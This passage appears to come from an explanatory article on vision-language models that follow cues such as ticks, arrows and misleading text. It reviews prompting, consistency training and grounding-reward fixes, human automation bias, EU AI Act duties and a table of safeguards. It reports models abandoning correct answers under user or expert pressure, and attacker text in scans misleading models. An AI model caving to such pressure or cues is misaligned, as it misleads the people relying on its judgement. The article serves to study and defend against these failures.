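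The system should record the blind answer before anyone compares it with the cue. If the model answers each version in a new conversation, the order doesn't affect its answers, because it can't remember the other version. But staff who already know the handler's decision can rerun an inconvenient blind answer or reword the prompt until the answer agrees with that decision. Order also matters for a human judge, who can't forget the tick after seeing it, and for a model that answers both versions in one conversation, because the tick stays in its context.

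Running the model twice roughly doubles the computing cost, which is usually small compared with the cost of the reviewers' time. Grabowski nevertheless considered a second pass unnecessary for exam grading.

### Tell the model to ignore the cue

Instructions are easy to add, but they seldom worked well in the cases described so far. Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that asking for evidence first didn't reliably reduce cue following, and instructions had little effect on an image judge or on models that read chest X-rays with the wrong report. The best prompts for web agents reduced their susceptibility by only about a third, and an ethical reminder helped just one of four models resist false text in cancer images. The prompt that Lu and colleagues compared with QuISE corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors caused by misleading text and made 2% to 13% of right answers wrong. For text-only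 models, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports gains of 1.6% to 3.6% from prompts that made the model check itself. Instructions aren't enough on their own because the cue remains in the input, and an instruction that helps one model can harm another.

A more elaborate prompt did better against pressure from users. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected 4,995 medical questions that some model had answered correctly before changing its answer under pressure. They used seven forms of pressure, such as an expert's correction or a claim that colleagues agreed on another answer. Their prompt, VIPER, has the model summarise the medical facts without the pressure, then take the role of a medical expert and cite visual findings before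 it answers. The model does this in one reply, without further training.

VIPER restored the right answer in an average of 40.6% of cases where a model had given in, compared with 24.5% for asking the model to reason step by step. Model averages ranged from 20.6% for LLaVA-7B to 94.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A much simpler prompt, which told the model to act as a confident expert, averaged 35.8% across its published results and beat VIPER on three of the 16 models, including two medical ones.

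Some of the recovered answers may also be luck. Over a quarter of the questions were yes/no, so any rewording that flipped a wrong answer to one of these would correct it. Xu and colleagues didn't include a neutral rewording to measure this effect. They also always put the pressure in the user's text, where the model could separate it from the image. If the pressure came from the image itself, such as a tick on a form, the model might include it in its summary of the facts as "the claim is marked as approved".

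### Train the model to resist

Training can have a larger effect than a prompt, as it did for Qwen2-VL-7B in Deng and colleagues' tests with misleading text. The training also lowered the model's accuracy by 6 points when the text was correct. In the 2025 work on text-only models, reinforcement learning improved truthfulness under sycophantic pressure by 31.9% to 46.4%. It is hard to tell what a model has learned, because it can score better on a test of misleading cues by ignoring all cues, including helpful ones.

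Consistency training addresses cues most directly. In the simplest version, a developer records the model's answer to a clean question, then trains the model to give the same answer when a cue is added, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that this method and another that matches the model's internal activity with and without the cue both made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues in prompts. The published tests seem to cover only written cues, so the effect of this training on responses to ticks and arrows is unknown.

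Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of consistency training on two small text-only models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training cue suggested an answer and always came before the question. In Gemma, two versions removed at least three quarters of the cases where a wrong cue of this kind had changed a right answer, and the other two removed about half. The benefit was smaller for kinds of cue not used in training.

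Training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues checked this on questions that the models got wrong without a cue. Before training, the models followed correct and wrong cues on more than half of these questions. The difference between the two reductions ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

That suits an insurer that wants a second opinion, but a clinic that wants the best overall estimate would lose useful information. A model also probably can't keep following only the correct cues on questions it can't answer on its own, unless checking a suggested answer is easier than finding one or the model has information about who made the cue.

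The effect of position should worry the insurer more. When cues came at the end of the prompt, two of the four versions reduced cue following by less than a tenth in both models. One version made Llama follow such cues more often than before. If image training behaves similarly, a model trained on ticks in one corner of a form could fail when the layout changes.

Training can also make a model appear more resistant to cues than it is. One trained version of Gemma answered "D" to 54% of questions without cues, and a model biased toward D will often seem to resist a cue for A, B or C. Gupta and colleagues found that much of this version's apparent advantage disappeared when they accounted for the bias. A paired test needs the condition without cues partly to detect such biases.

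### Does training a model to use the image help?

A different approach rewards the model for depending on the picture. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with pairs of similar medical images that had different right answers. The reward for each answer was

reward = 1 if the answer is right + 0.5 if the answer changes when the similar image replaces the real one

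A model that ignores the picture can still earn the first part by guessing well from the question, but it can't earn the second. The resulting model, CORAL, answered 63.3% of 400 test questions correctly, up from 56.5% before training. The researchers also measured what they call the visual hallucination rate, the share of questions that a model got wrong with the real image but right when software had shuffled pieces of it. This rate fell from 14.0% to 6.0%.

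Other results from the same test make it doubtful that CORAL relies on the image more. Its accuracy with a blank grey image rose by 7.5 points, slightly more than its accuracy with the real image. It also gave the same answer with the real and the shuffled image 69.8% of the time, up from 51.8%. Changing its answer less often gave it fewer chances to be right only with the shuffled image, which accounts for part of the fall from 14.0% to 6.0%. The published figures imply that the share of questions it got right only with the real image also fell, from 26.8% to 22.5%.

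Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the problem with shuffled images and some overlap between the training and test collections. Even a successful version of the method might not help the insurer, because the tick is part of the image. Rewarding a model for using the image doesn't teach it to use the dented door and ignore the tick.

A model that describes images reliably may still give in when people contradict it. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested six VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,151 medical questions. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best hallucination score, but it abandoned its right answers every time a supposed expert, panel or guideline contradicted them. IDEFICS2-8B kept 30% of its right answers on one of the three question sets but had a much worse hallucination score.

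The researchers describe this as a trade-off between grounding (keeping to what the image shows) and resistance to sycophancy. Across 18 combinations of model and question set, the correlation between their hallucination and sycophancy scores was −0.53, which is statistically significant if the combinations are independent. But each model appears three times, so they may not be. Averaging each model's scores gives a correlation of −0.49, which is not significant.

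The scoring method probably creates part of the correlation. The hallucination score measures how uncertain the model's output is, so a confident model tends to get a low score. The sycophancy score weights each abandoned answer by the model's original confidence, so a confident model gets a high one. Qwen3-VL's average confidence on one set was 0.914, and its sycophancy score was 0.915. LLaVA-1.5 did badly on both measures, with a high hallucination score and almost no resistance.

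Aranya and Desai suggest that training models to follow users' instructions may improve grounding while making models more obedient. They didn't train any models, so we can't tell from their study whether training for one property harms the other. Their suggestion is still a good reason to measure both before and after training. Better evidence of a downside comes from Deng and colleagues, who found a 6-point loss when the text was correct, and from Gupta and colleagues, whose models became less influenced by correct cues.

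### Human reviewers follow suggestions too

A person who reviews the model's answers can copy them, just as the model can copy a tick in the image. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that this tendency, called automation bias, can be strong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

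| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right (%) | Right when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists incorrectly rated more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch a model's errors can't assume that they will judge as well with the model as they would without it.

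Explanations might make bad advice easier to recognise. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and CT or MRI images. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis only, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

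The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. But the advice with reasoning was also more often correct. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first diagnosis was right on 65%. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not a significant one when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

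Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their figures for wrong advice don't support this well:

| What the radiologist saw | Gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 25.0 to 30.6 |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | 30.4 |
| List of five diagnoses | 63.3 to 80.0 |

The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as without it, so the reasoning apparently didn't help them reject wrong diagnoses. The list of alternatives did worst, although it is supposed to discourage fixing on one diagnosis. These percentages come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and a radiologist could have made the same mistake without any advice. GPT-4 is also long out of date, but people's response to confident advice may change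 more slowly than models do.

A reviewer who sees the same tick as the model isn't an independent check on it. Suppose both judge 50 claims that the handler got wrong, and each misses 20% of the mistakes without the tick and 68% with it, like the model in the earlier example. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, the number of mistakes that both miss is:

- 2 if neither sees the tick (50 × 0.2 × 0.2)
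- 7 if only one of them sees it (50 × 0.68 × 0.2)
- 23 if both see it (50 × 0.68 × 0.68)

The extra reviewer therefore adds much less protection than the organisation is paying for. The model's explanation may not mention the tick, and people who supervise web agents can also overlook a ticked box.

The reviewer should record a decision from the evidence before seeing the tick, the model's answer or its explanation. This takes longer than approving a finished answer. The insurer should also mix some unflagged claims in with the flagged ones. In the example above, the handler's decision was sound in 190 of the 230 flagged claims, so reviewers who know a claim is flagged may soon learn to dismiss the flag.

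### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Awareness is a modest requirement, since reviewers who know about the bias still see the suggestion. The article doesn't require reviewers to decide before they see the system's answer.

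Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers must also protect it against outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses, where appropriate with measures against inputs designed to make the model fail. False text that an attacker adds to a scan closely fits this last description. A handler's mistaken tick probably falls under the general robustness requirement. The article does not require a paired test, but one would be a natural way to show that a system complies.

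These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists directly, including exam grading. The later one covers AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not handling car repair claims, so the insurer's second opinion would probably fall outside these two articles.

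Guidance for medical devices can be even more general. Zafar and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 action plan for AI in medical software to support the need to understand how such software fails. The plan covers bias and robustness in broad terms but sets no test for scans already marked with arrows, calipers or ink. A manufacturer would have to decide whether to compare marked and unmarked versions.

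### Matching the safeguard to the cue

The right safeguard depends on whether the cue carries evidence and on what the system does with its answer.

| Cue and decision | Main safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handler's tick, when the insurer wants a second opinion | Cover both boxes and compare the blind answer with the tick | The model and the handler make the same mistake |
| Ruler or calipers, when the size matters | Keep the mark and check the measurement against the image | The measurement is wrong |
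| Arrow on a scan, when the model has to diagnose | Use the unannotated scan first, then the marked one, and have a person review any change | Both answers miss the lesion |
| Answer key, when the model has to read handwriting | Read the page without the key first, then review readings that the key changes | The model misreads the letter both times |
| Earlier report or draft note, when the hospital wants an independent reading | Record the reading of the image first and check that the report belongs to the patient | The reviewer reads the report before the image |
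| Text from an unknown source, on a scan or form | Find and mask text that the task doesn't need, and show a person the original | The software overlooks the text or removes something necessary |
| Caption on a generated picture, when the model scores the match | Remove text that the instruction didn't request before scoring, and penalise it separately | The text hides part of the picture |
| Preselected extra on a web page, when an agent submits the form | Have separate software clear optional boxes or ask the user about each one before submission | The page presents the extra as compulsory |
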